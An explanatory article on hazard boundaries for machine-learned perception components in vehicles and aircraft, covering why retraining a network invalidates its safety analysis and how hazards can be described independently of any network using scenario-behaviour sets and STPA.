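# Describing hazards independently of a particular neural network, so that safety analysis survives retraining

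## What is a hazard boundary?

A hazard boundary separates the cases in which a system violates a safety requirement from those in which it does not. The term is used in safety engineering for cars, aircraft, robots and similar machines. Many of these now contain a learned component, a part that gets its behaviour from training on data, such as a program that finds pedestrians in camera images. A network is one trained version of a learned component, with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

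Safety engineers start with hazard analysis. They list the ways a system could cause harm, trace each one to its causes, judge how likely and severe it is, and then design safeguards. A learned component makes the tracing harder because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that perception built with machine learning will never be perfect and that the whole system must be designed to allow for its mistakes. Engineers therefore need to know which mistakes lead to harm, and under which conditions. They can then build a runtime monitor, a separate part that watches the system in use and triggers a fallback, such as stopping at the roadside, when a hazard is near. But what they learn about one network's mistakes often applies only to that network, and may no longer be true after retraining.

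### The closed loop

Many researchers use a taxiing aircraft as their standard small example. Boeing built an experimental system, TaxiNet, that uses a camera to keep an aircraft near the centreline of a runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes a forward-facing camera on the right wing, a neural network and a hand-written controller. From each image the network estimates the aircraft's offset, meaning its distance to the left or right of the centreline, and its heading error, the angle between its nose and the centreline. The controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

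The equations in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) allow a trip round the loop with numbers, for a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. The steering angle is

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

where p̂ is the estimated offset in metres and θ̂ the estimated heading error in degrees. Suppose the aircraft is 2 m to the right of the centreline, with right counting as positive, and points straight ahead. The camera takes an image of this scene. If the network's estimates are correct, the steering angle is −1.48 degrees and the nose swings back towards the line. At this speed each degree of heading carries the aircraft about 9 cm sideways per second, so the next image comes from a slightly different place, and the next steering command differs slightly too. Now suppose the network places the aircraft 2 m to the left. The steering angle becomes +1.48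 degrees, the aircraft turns outwards, and the next image comes from a position nearer the runway's edge.

In a closed loop, outputs change the system's motion, and the motion changes the next inputs. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) divides this loop into four parts: the camera, the network, the controller, and the dynamics (the physics of how the aircraft moves). Only the network is trained. The camera can produce many different images from the same position, depending on light and weather.

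### Scenarios, requirements and behaviour

A scenario is the set of conditions outside the system during a run. Fremont and colleagues described each scenario with six values: the aircraft's starting position along the runway, its starting position across the runway, its starting angle, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. Every scenario should lie within the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which engineers designed the system, such as dry roads in daylight. The domain still allows a great many scenarios, and it is hard to enforce because, as the National Academies point out, a detector that uses a camera to check for fog will itself make errors.

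A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, for example an aircraft close to the runway's edge with its nose pointing outwards. A safety requirement turns the worry into something that a test can check. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, take the requirement that the aircraft shall stay within 5 metres of the centreline and compute, at each time step,

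|actual offset| − 5 m.

An aircraft 2 m from the line scores −3, at 4.5 m it scores −0.5, and at 6 m it scores +1. Zero or more is a violation. The offset in this formula is the true one, from satellite positioning, so the network's estimate affects the score only through the steering. A number is more useful than a verdict of pass or fail because it also gives the margin. (Fremont and colleagues use a similar number with the opposite sign, where negative values mark a violation.)

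People choose the limit on how far an aircraft may stray from the centerline. Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues a limit of 1.5 m. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 8 m, the edge of their taxiway, and Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, used 10 m, the edge of their runway. An aircraft 6 m from the centerline exceeds the 1.5 m limit but not the 8 m or 10 m limits. A hazard boundary always depends on a stated requirement, so it changes when the requirement changes.

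Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, put these pieces into one notation. A system s contains a network m and runs in a scenario u. The simulation result, Π(u,s,m), is the sequence of snapshots ⟨e₁, e₂, …⟩ of the environment, one for each time step. For a requirement r, the function f(r, Π) measures how badly the run violated r, and the run counts as a violation when

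f(r, Π) > ε

for a small threshold ε that the analyst fixes in advance. For the taxiing aircraft, f could be the largest value of |actual offset| − 5 m over the whole run.

The component behaviour, Bₘ, is the sequence of the learned component's input and output pairs during a run. For TaxiNet, each pair is an image and its corresponding estimate. The whole sequence matters because errors can change from moment to moment. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites a fatal crash in which the driving software classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, with different forecasts of the path ahead.

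### Component error and system hazard

Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on stored test images. Accuracy of this kind does not settle whether the system is safe.

Some errors do no harm. Sharifi and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car whose software mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it. Chakraborty and Bansal make the same point with a fast drone, for which a given error is far worse near a wall than in an empty hallway. In the taxiing case, a network that always estimates the aircraft's position as 1 m too far to the right makes the aircraft settle 1 m to the left of the line. The aircraft could taxi the length of the runway this way without exceeding a 5 m limit.

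Errors that look negligible can also add up. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three steering networks for cars in 90 scenarios, once on stored images and once in the closed loop of a simulator. A network passed on images if its average steering error stayed below 2.5 degrees, and it passed in the loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two results disagreed in 45.5, 63.3 and 60.0 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the network. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed on images but failed in the loop. In one scenario the steering error was below 1 degree on every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre. The percentages depend on the chosen pass marks, but the rank correlation between the two measures does not, and it was below 0.5 for all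 three networks.

A network's average accuracy doesn't show where its errors fall. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted TaxiNet's offset estimates for 11,108 images into five bands across the taxiway. The network chose the right band for 62 per cent of the images overall and for 84 per cent of those taken near the centreline. For images taken in the leftmost band, it was right only 25 per cent of the time, and it placed another 38 per cent in the central band. If the network also estimates the heading as "straight", the controller does nothing, even though the aircraft is near the edge of the taxiway. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score for object and lane detection, similarly argues that a system can do well on the usual detection scores and still make the misdetection that causes a severe accident.

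The kind of perception error also matters. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights 18,356 times, with and without artificial perception errors. Missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by about 5.2, and delayed information by about 1.8. The estimate for a linear drift in perception was 1.46, but the confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 2.74, so the experiment doesn't establish whether such drift causes collisions. The drift did bring the car closer to other vehicles.

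Even a perfect network would not guarantee safety. Chakraborty and Bansal computed the starting states from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway, first with the real network and then with an imaginary one whose estimates are always correct. The unsafe set shrank but did not disappear, as one would expect, since an aircraft can start at the edge pointing outwards. When Fremont and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with the true values in the runs where TaxiNet had failed, every failure vanished. This is consistent with the first result because they had only allowed starting positions from which the aircraft could reach the centreline in time. Sharifi and colleagues (2023) add that some accidents come from unsafe interactions between components that may each be reliable alone.

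### Two places to draw the boundary

Most work on failure boundaries holds the network fixed and varies the scenario. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) does this for seven driving agents (complete driving programs, most of them learned) in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In one series of tests, two parked cars left a corridor, which the researchers narrowed step by step. They placed each agent's boundary at the width where its chance of a clean pass crosses one half. The boundary was 2.51 m for HiP-AD and 3.38 m for SimLingo. In a 3 m corridor, HiP-AD usually gets through cleanly, while SimLingo, which never stops for a narrow gap, usually hits a parked car. The boundaries differ even though the scenario is the same, because each boundary describes an agent.

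Chakraborty and Bansal's map of unsafe starting states is also a boundary over scenarios for one network. Part of the map results from a weakness in that network, and a network without the weakness would have a different map. Near one stretch of the runway, the network's daytime estimates followed a painted side marking as if it were the centreline, and the aircraft rolled off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied normally from the same start. It also taxied normally at night, when the marking was too dark to see.

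Sharifi and colleagues (2023) instead draw the boundary in a space where each point is a pair (u, Bₘ), a scenario together with a component behaviour. The boundary separates the pairs that violate the requirement from those that do not. The same scenario can therefore appear in pairs on both sides. For example, starting 2 m to the right of the centreline is safe when the estimates are correct and unsafe when they always have the wrong sign.

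The hazard boundary for TaxiNet's steering law can be worked out by hand in a simple case. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, and the network estimates the offset correctly but the heading with a constant error of h degrees. The aircraft settles where it points straight ahead and the steering angle is zero, which means 0.74 p = −0.44 h, where p is the offset in metres. This is an offset of about 0.59 m for each degree of error. An error of 5 degrees therefore puts the aircraft 3 m to one side, while 10 degrees puts it almost 6 m to one side, beyond the 5 m limit. The boundary lies at about 8.4 degrees. It also depends on the scenario, because a larger error would be harmless on a run too short for the aircraft to drift past the limit. The calculation uses only the steering law, the aircraft's motion and the requirement, so the boundary does not depend on any network.

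The two kinds of boundary are related because a network's behaviour across scenarios forms a set of scenario-behaviour pairs within the larger space. The network's boundary over scenarios shows where that set crosses from safe pairs to unsafe ones. A different network produces a different set of pairs within the same space.

The larger space is far too big to explore exhaustively, so Sharifi and colleagues use a search algorithm. It also contains many behaviours that no real network would ever produce. They accept these extra behaviours on the grounds that a system will never reach them in operation. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) similarly begins its formal analysis of the taxiing aircraft by letting the estimates be arbitrarily wrong.

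### Why the boundary is a matter of probability

The boundary is a sharp line in the hand calculation, but it blurs in simulation, partly because the same test does not always give the same result. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), pedestrians in CARLA move at random even when the tester fixes the seed, the number that is supposed to make random choices repeatable. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 repetitions of an identical driving simulation came out differently even without sensor noise. It attributes this to software modules that run asynchronously, so that small differences in computing time affect the outcome, and to a non-deterministic optimisation program inside the motion controller.

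Such variation does not always change the safety verdict. Bulat and colleagues repeated one CARLA test with the same seed and got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The two runs were identical until a collision, so both would have failed a requirement that forbids collisions.

Sharifi and colleagues (2023) give a further reason, which would apply even if the simulator were perfectly repeatable. Two nearly identical points can have different outcomes, because other networks in the system may respond very differently to nearly identical inputs. A region of the space will then contain both safe and unsafe points. They therefore call a region 5%-unsafe if more than 5 per cent of its points violate the requirement. One can estimate where a point lies by sampling its neighbourhood. If 14 of 200 nearby points are unsafe, the estimate is 7 per cent, and the point is probably inside a 5%-unsafe region.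 If the estimate is close to 5 per cent, the point is near the boundary.

An expert in the application has to choose the percentage. Bulat and colleagues use one half, which suits their purpose of comparing agents, but few people would accept it as a safety limit for a car. The result can also depend on the simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), one lane-keeping network drove the same road in three simulators, failing in two and passing in the third. More runs would make the estimate for each simulator more precise, but they wouldn't show which simulator is closest to a real road.

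## Why does retraining invalidate a hazard boundary?

Once engineers have fixed the rest of the system and the safety requirement, every network has its own set of hazardous scenarios. In the notation of Sharifi and colleagues, the set for a network m is

H(m) = { u : f(r, Π(u,s,m)) > ε }

The set H(m) contains every scenario u in which the system s, containing the network m, violates the requirement r. If repeated runs of a scenario can end differently, H(m) can instead contain the scenarios whose probability of a violation exceeds a chosen threshold. The edge of H(m) is the network's hazard boundary.

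Retraining means changing a network's weights through further or fresh training while keeping its task and output format the same. It replaces m with another network, m′. The system, the requirement and the threshold stay the same, but the simulation result is now Π(u,s,m′), so some scenarios may stop exceeding ε and others may start. Those that start to exceed it, written H(m′) \ H(m), are the dangerous ones, because every analysis of the old network lists them as safe.

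In a closed loop, retraining also changes which inputs the network receives. Two networks steering from the same starting position receive the same first image, but later images differ once the networks' outputs differ. In the taxiing example, if the old network's heading estimate has a constant error of 2 degrees, the aircraft settles about 1.2 m from the centreline under the steering law, and most of the images in its test records come from there. If retraining raises the error to 6 degrees, the aircraft settles about 3.6 m out, where the records hold few images or none. This is still within a 5 m limit if the error stays at 6 degrees that far from the centreline. That would be a risky assumption for TaxiNet, because its offset estimates were much worse near the edge of the taxiway than near the centre. Counting the new network's errors on the old recordings would therefore not show whether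 the aircraft stays within the limit.

### A braking example

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance from camera images, and the car starts to brake 0.5 seconds after the estimate falls to 80 m. The car must stop at least 1.5 m short of the obstacle. Overestimates are dangerous because they make the car brake too late.

The car covers 10 m during the delay. It then needs v²/2a metres to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. That is 40 m on a dry road, at 5 m/s², and 66.7 m on a wet one, at 3 m/s². The largest overestimates it can tolerate are therefore

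dry: 80 − 10 − 40 − 1.5 = 28.5 m

wet: 80 − 10 − 66.7 − 1.5 ≈ 1.8 m

Now compare network A with its retrained successor, network B.

| Road | Tolerable overestimate | Largest overestimate, A | Smallest gap to obstacle, A | Largest overestimate, B | Smallest gap to obstacle, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 28.5 m | 20 m | 10 m | 5 m | 25 m |
| Wet | 1.8 m | 1 m | 2.3 m | 3 m | 0.3 m |

On a wet road, B can stop the car 0.3 m from the obstacle, which violates the requirement, so the wet road is in H(B) although it is not in H(A). B is still the better network by most measures. Its largest error on any road is 5 m, compared with 20 m for A. Weighted by how often each road condition occurs, B's average error limit is lower than A's whenever more than about 12 per cent of the driving is on dry roads.

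Replacing network A with B made the claim "the car is safe on wet roads" false. An overestimate of more than 1.8 m on a wet road at this speed is still hazardous, and will be with the next network too, because that tolerance follows from the speed, the delay, the braking, the trigger distance and the required gap, none of which changed.

Retraining can also leave a boundary around conditions that are no longer hazardous. If an earlier network had overestimated by 30 m on dry roads, its engineers might have added a monitor that slows the car there. With B in the car, the monitor would slow it unnecessarily.

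### How training moves errors

The braking figures are invented, but updates do shift errors from some inputs to others in this way. Researchers who study image classifiers call it a negative flip when the old network got an input right and the new one gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs for which this happens.

The term "negative flip" goes back to Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They trained the same network design twice on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The error rates were nearly identical, at 30.24 and 30.29 per cent, but on 6.44 per cent of the test images the second network was wrong where the first had been right. About one in five of the second network's mistakes was therefore new. Since the totals nearly match, almost as many images must have flipped the other way. Replacing AlexNet,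 an early design, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced a negative flip rate of 3 per cent.

If the two networks had erred independently of each other, about 21 per cent of the images would have flipped from right to wrong. The measured rate is less than a third of that, because some images are hard for both. A list of the old network's weaknesses is therefore still a useful guide to where the new one may fail, but it doesn't replace testing the new network.

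Recent negative flip rates are no lower. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on half of ImageNet's categories and its successor on all of them. The negative flip rate on the old categories was 9.15 per cent. On CIFAR100, a collection of small pictures, it was 14.04 per cent. When the successor also had a larger architecture, error on the old ImageNet categories fell from 25.55 to 22.32 per cent, but the negative flip rate was still 6.14 per cent. Unlike plain retraining, these updates also add categories, and Ricci and colleagues expect negative flips to be most common in that situation.

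Networks in safety systems usually make fewer errors than these classifiers, so fewer flips are possible. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) give an example with high accuracy in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. Their neural network classified computer network sessions as harmless or as attacks. They trained it on 40 per cent of their data, then retrained it on 80 per cent, and tested both versions on the same 170,603 sessions. Accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but the retrained version misclassified 784 sessions that the first version had classified correctly. These were under half a per cent of the test set. At 99 per cent accuracy, the retrained version made about 1,700 errors, so nearly half of them were new.

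Bloomfield and colleagues also describe how such flips could matter in a car that measures distance with both a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner). The camera network may happen to be right in the cases where the lidar fails. Retraining could improve the camera network on average but make it wrong in those cases, so that both fail together. The researchers had not tested this, but they found no reason in their results to rule it out.

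Part of the explanation lies in how training works. Each step changes the weights in the direction that lowers the average error on a batch of examples, and the same weights serve every input. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, compared this average direction with the direction that each single example would have favoured. For many examples the two conflicted, so the step made the network worse on them. When the researchers restricted training to steps that suited every example, many of the flips during training disappeared, but some remained. The restriction is also hard to apply at scale: they tried it on 1,000 images. (Other training methods reduce flips more cheaply, but none of those tested by Ricci and colleagues removes them all.)

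A signal that showed which inputs had flipped would save engineers from checking each one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested possible signals in language models, including the model's confidence and the difference between the old and new outputs, and found that none worked everywhere. Language models are very different from distance estimation, so this is only weak evidence that the problem is hard there too.

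### Do different driving models fail in the same scenarios?

A negative flip on a photograph may have no consequence for a vehicle. Researchers who search for scenarios that make driving models crash provide more direct evidence about H(m), but their 2026 results are mixed.

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, searched for attacks on SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two planners that choose the path a car will follow. The same search found different weaknesses in each. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on approaches, while those on SparseDrive included both, as well as cars braking in front. The researchers then trained each planner further on 50 of the resulting scenes and measured how often it crashed in a separate set of simulated emergencies. DiffusionDrive's collision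 rate fell from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent after training on scenes aimed at it, but only to 30.8 per cent after training on scenes aimed at SparseDrive.

The effect was much weaker in the other direction. SparseDrive went from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent with its own scenes and to 15.7 per cent with DiffusionDrive's. The experiment measures how much a planner learns from another's failures, which only roughly indicates whether it would have failed in the same places.

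*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for shared failures. It trains a nearby vehicle to cause collisions that the car could physically avoid. Scenarios developed against one controller made three controllers crash in 89 per cent of runs on average. However, all three controllers received only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the forward speed, the turning speed, and whether there was a vehicle in front. With so little information about the surrounding traffic, they probably miss the same hazards.

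In a second test, with more varied driving programs, Ruan and colleagues generated 100 scenarios involving left turns across oncoming traffic, using the autopilot built into the CARLA simulator. They then replayed the scenarios with seven programs, including the autopilot. All seven crashed in some scenarios, at rates from 11 per cent for the autopilot to 88 per cent for one of the simple controllers. Two programs that use learned planning and much richer input crashed in 15 and 16 per cent.

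*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) kept a trained attacking vehicle unchanged and swapped the planner it faced. A careful and competent human driver would have avoided 88.7 per cent of the collisions with the original planner, and 87.8 and 86.0 per cent with two others. The attacker reacts to whichever planner it meets, so the scenarios weren't the same, and the similar percentages are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. They also don't measure how often collisions occurred.

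These results are compatible because some scenarios leave so little room that most driving programs fail in them, while others expose a weakness in one program. H(m) contains both kinds, and a search run only against m does not show which is which.

All of this evidence about retraining is indirect, because it compares different planners, which differ in design and often in training data or sensors. Two versions of one network share a design and usually most of their training data, so their hazard sets may overlap more than those of SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive.

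### Retrained versions of one driving network

Direct evidence is scarcer. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers trained one driving model twelve times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 42 per cent. Starting from weights already trained on ImageNet reduced the variation on empty roads from 23 to 4 per cent, but in dense traffic only to 38 per cent. By this measure, retraining on the same data can change how often a driving network fails.

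Further training on difficult cases can make a network better or worse. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) compares its own method of generating such cases with a rival method, using a network that steers a simulated car. Retraining on cases from its own method improved the success rate on every test track where the original network had ever succeeded. Retraining on cases from the rival method lowered the rate from 70 to 57 per cent on one track and from 56 to below 15 per cent on another. All the retrained networks still succeeded every time on the track used for the original training, so testing there would not have revealed these declines.

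The taxiing aircraft is a milder example. When Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on a fresh set of simulated images, some of the failures remained. They then trained it on a set with extra images of the failure cases. This network did better overall, but the aircraft still left the runway in 0.5 per cent of runs, which they could find out only by testing the new network in the closed loop.

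Seyam and colleagues report the closest real counterpart to networks A and B. They trained one version of SparseDrive further on attacks aimed at it, and three others on other kinds of generated scene. Those three crashed less often in the simulated emergencies, at rates between 17.9 and 23.8 per cent, compared with 28.0 per cent before the extra training. However, their collision rate on recordings of ordinary driving rose from 0.094 per cent to between 0.114 and 0.135 per cent. Chance may account for part of that rise, because the numbers are small and the largest increase also varied most between training runs. Two of the three also scored slightly lower with stationary obstacles, although they improved with oncoming and crossing vehicles. The version trained on attacks aimed at SparseDrive showed neither problem, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

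Retraining can also make most of an old hazard list obsolete by removing the hazards. Ruan and colleagues took a controller that crashed in 85 per cent of their held-out test scenes and trained it further on generated scenarios, separately for each type of traffic situation. Its average crash rate fell to 7 per cent. The situations in which crashes remained depended on the training data. With *ScenePilot*'s scenarios, the retrained controllers crashed in 12.5 per cent of lane changes and 20 per cent of encounters with an obstacle straight ahead. With scenarios from another generator, ChatScene, the figures were 55 and 5 per cent. Each figure is based on about 40 test scenes.

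These experiments mostly report rates, which don't show which runs changed outcome. If a network's success on a track rises from 70 to 80 per cent, as many as 20 per cent of the runs could be new failures. To find H(m′) \ H(m), researchers would have to match the old and new results scenario by scenario, and repeat each run often enough to separate the effect of retraining from the simulator's variation.

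### Test miles from an earlier version

Suppose a fleet has driven a long way with the old network and had very few accidents. How much does this record count in favour of the new one? Let p(m) be the probability that a randomly chosen trip presents a scenario in H(m). Then

p(m′) = p(m) − P(H(m) \ H(m′)) + P(H(m′) \ H(m))

The old mileage is evidence about p(m). The middle term is the benefit of the update from removing hazards. The last term is the probability of meeting a new hazard. By definition, the old network handled the new hazard scenarios safely, so they appear as successes in its record no matter how many miles it drove. For example, a million safe stops on wet roads with network A would provide no evidence about network B's 3 m overestimates.

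Even rare new hazards matter. Suppose the old network causes a violation once in 100 million miles, and retraining adds hazards that a car meets once in 10 million miles. If the update removes none of the old hazards, violations become eleven times as frequent. The new version would need to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting even one of the new hazards, so repeating the road tests after every update is hardly practical. Bloomfield and colleagues cite an estimate that showing a car's safety by driving alone takes hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the test fleets of the time decades or centuries.

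The old record still shows how often cars meet stationary obstacles on wet roads, how well the brakes work and how other drivers behave, because none of this depends on the weights. The record can also count towards the new network if somebody can show that the two versions behave alike where it matters, but that requires evidence about the new network.

Engineers can also rerun old failures after an update. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) turns a failure found in simulation into a family of similar scenarios, which engineers rerun to see whether the fault persists, weakens or disappears. This checks scenarios in and around a known part of H(m), but it isn't designed to find new hazards elsewhere. The reruns also need a repeatable simulator. When Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart in simulation, the timing varied from run to run, and they warned that a different result after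 a change to the system might not be caused by that change.

In a later set of templates for safety arguments, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) expect developers to retest a retrained component and show that it performs at least as well as before. The ImageNet results show why equal average performance is too weak a test for this purpose. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues acknowledge that the full impact of changing a learned component may be hard to determine, and they suggest releasing updates to a few vehicles first. They also point out that leaving a known flaw in place may be riskier than updating.

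### Methods tied to one network

Many of the established tools for finding or excluding hazards take a particular network as their input. Two of them, Verisig and NNV, produce proofs about closed-loop systems. They start with a set of possible states, such as all positions within 1 m of the centreline, and compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every output the network could give from those states. They use this to work out every state the system could reach next, then repeat the process. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the whole period examined. Every step of the calculation depends on the network's weights. Verisig rewrites the network as a system of differential equations so that it can analyse the network and the vehicle's motion together. Retraining changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies as it stands, although later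 methods can sometimes reuse parts of it.

DeepJanus looks for failures rather than proving there are none. It searches for pairs of very similar inputs where the network handles one and fails on the other. The inputs might be two roads with almost the same bends. Each pair marks a place on that network's boundary. A retrained network may handle both roads or fail on both.

For such tools, the tie to one network is also an advantage, because the results apply to the network that will control the vehicle. The disadvantage is that the analysis has to be repeated when that network changes. Seyam and colleagues' search uses a copy of the planner's decision-making layers, so changing those layers means making a new copy and searching again. A search for 50 scenes takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, and turning the scenes into realistic video takes another 70. The search can still miss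 a lot, because on ordinary driving data the copy of DiffusionDrive predicted only 54 per cent of the real planner's collisions.

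## How can a hazard be described without naming a network?

In the braking example, the tolerable overestimates stayed the same when network B replaced network A. The same approach works for any system in which a network affects the outcome only through its outputs.

Suppose engineers disconnect the network and feed an invented sequence of outputs into the rest of the system. The controller, the brakes and the vehicle's motion respond to the numbers they receive, whatever produced them. The simulation result therefore depends on the scenario u, the system s and the component behaviour B, so Π(u,s,B) can stand in place of Π(u,s,m). The set of hazardous combinations is

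K = { (u, B) : f(r, Π(u,s,B)) > ε }

K contains every pair of a scenario and a behaviour that together violate the requirement r. K depends on the rest of the system, but its definition does not include a network. As with H(m), a probability threshold can replace the strict condition if repeated runs end differently.

Nobody has to invent the inputs, which are also part of a behaviour, because they follow from the scenario and the outputs.

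Now let Bₘ(u) be the behaviour of a particular network m in scenario u. Its set of hazardous scenarios follows from K:

H(m) = { u : (u, Bₘ(u)) ∈ K }

Network m is safe over a range of scenarios U if the pair (u, Bₘ(u)) lies outside K for every u in U. In the braking example, K contains wet roads paired with overestimates above 1.8 m and dry roads paired with overestimates above 28.5 m. Network B exceeds only the wet-road limit, so H(B) contains only the wet road. Retraining changes Bₘ, and therefore H(m), but does not change K.

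To describe hazards without naming a network, Sharifi and colleagues look for "combinations of conditions and MLC behaviors, without referring to a specific MLC implementation", where MLC stands for machine learning component.

### An argument with two premises

Nobody knows K exactly for a realistic system, so engineers have to work with a description of it, D. The argument that network m is safe over U then has two premises:

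1. D contains every hazardous combination.
2. In every scenario in U, the behaviour of m stays outside D.

Engineers can establish premise 1 once and keep it as long as the rest of the system and the requirement stay the same. Premise 2 is about the specific network, so it needs a new conformance check after every retraining.

D may be larger than K, but it must include all of K. In the braking example, the engineers would reject network A, which is safe, if they cautiously set the wet-road limit at 0.5 m, but they would accept network B, which is unsafe, if they forgot wet roads. To reject as few safe networks as possible, some proof methods search for the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the outputs that still guarantees safety.

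Splitting the argument this way reduces verification, but the conformance check still has to cover every scenario in U. The amount of work saved depends on the form of D. If D is a limit on each single estimate, such as 1.8 m on a wet road, engineers can test the network on images with known distances without simulating the car's motion. The images must then cover every situation the car could reach while its estimates stay within the limit. If D applies to whole sequences of outputs, engineers have to run the new network in the closed loop, which may take nearly as much work as testing the system from scratch.

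### Unsafe control actions

Before neural networks became common in vehicles, safety engineers already described hazards without reference to their causes. One method for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Older methods mostly look for parts that fail, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) describes such accidents as increasingly common in complex systems. Analysts using STPA list the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw a diagram of the controllers and their commands, and ask when each command would be hazardous.

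An unsafe control action is a command, or the omission of a necessary one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context if everything else goes as badly as it can. Analysts check whether each command could be unsafe in four ways: when it is not given, when it is given, when it is given at the wrong time, and when it is given for the wrong length of time. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the automatic brake of an airliner as an example. It is unsafe for the brake to do nothing during the landing roll, to engage during a normal take-off, to engage too late after touchdown, or to release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

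The context has to be the true state of the system, not the controller's estimate of it. The entry should read "the automatic brake engages during a normal take-off" rather than "the automatic brake engages when it wrongly detects a landing", because the false detection is only one possible cause of the action, and analysts look for causes in a later step. This keeps the entry independent of any particular controller, since retraining might remove the false detection, but braking during take-off would still be hazardous. The analysts then turn each entry into a constraint, such as "the automatic brake must not engage during a normal take-off".

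The hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints remain valid after retraining, but the list of causes may not, because it includes flaws in the controller's decision-making.

Not every version of STPA separates the two. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted the method to a delivery drone whose network learned to fly by trial and error. They argue that checking all combinations of continuous states and actions quickly becomes intractable, and that engineers cannot read the decision rules off the network. So they find unsafe actions by testing the trained network with sensor noise, delays and wind. They use the results to retrain it, then test again and redefine the unsafe actions. The list of unsafe actions therefore describes one network, much as H(m) does. Only the general requirements, such as staying at least 0.25 m from obstacles, stay the same after retraining.

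### Context tables

Before Thomas's thesis, analysts using STPA had no systematic way to find the hazardous contexts. Thomas proposed splitting the context into variables with a few possible values each, listing every combination in a table, and judging each row. His introductory example is a controller for train doors. The hazards are doors that close on a person, doors that open while the train is moving or away from a platform, and people who cannot get out in an emergency. The table below combines his results for giving and not giving the command to open the doors.

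| Train | Emergency | Position | Opening the doors | Not opening the doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Any | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Moving | Yes | Any | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | Hazardous only if too late | Hazardous |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | No | At platform | Not hazardous | Hazardous if someone is in the doorway |

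Thomas notes that the results apply whether a person or a program ends up controlling the doors. They would also apply to a neural network, both before and after retraining.

He also put the method into mathematical form. Let HP(a,c) mean that giving command a in context c causes a hazard, and HNP(a,c) that not giving it causes one. Let R(a,c) mean that the controller is required to give the command. A safe set of requirements must satisfy

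HP(a,c) ⇒ not R(a,c)

HNP(a,c) ⇒ R(a,c)

A computer can generate the rows and derive R from the completed table, but early in a design, engineers usually have to judge which rows are hazardous.

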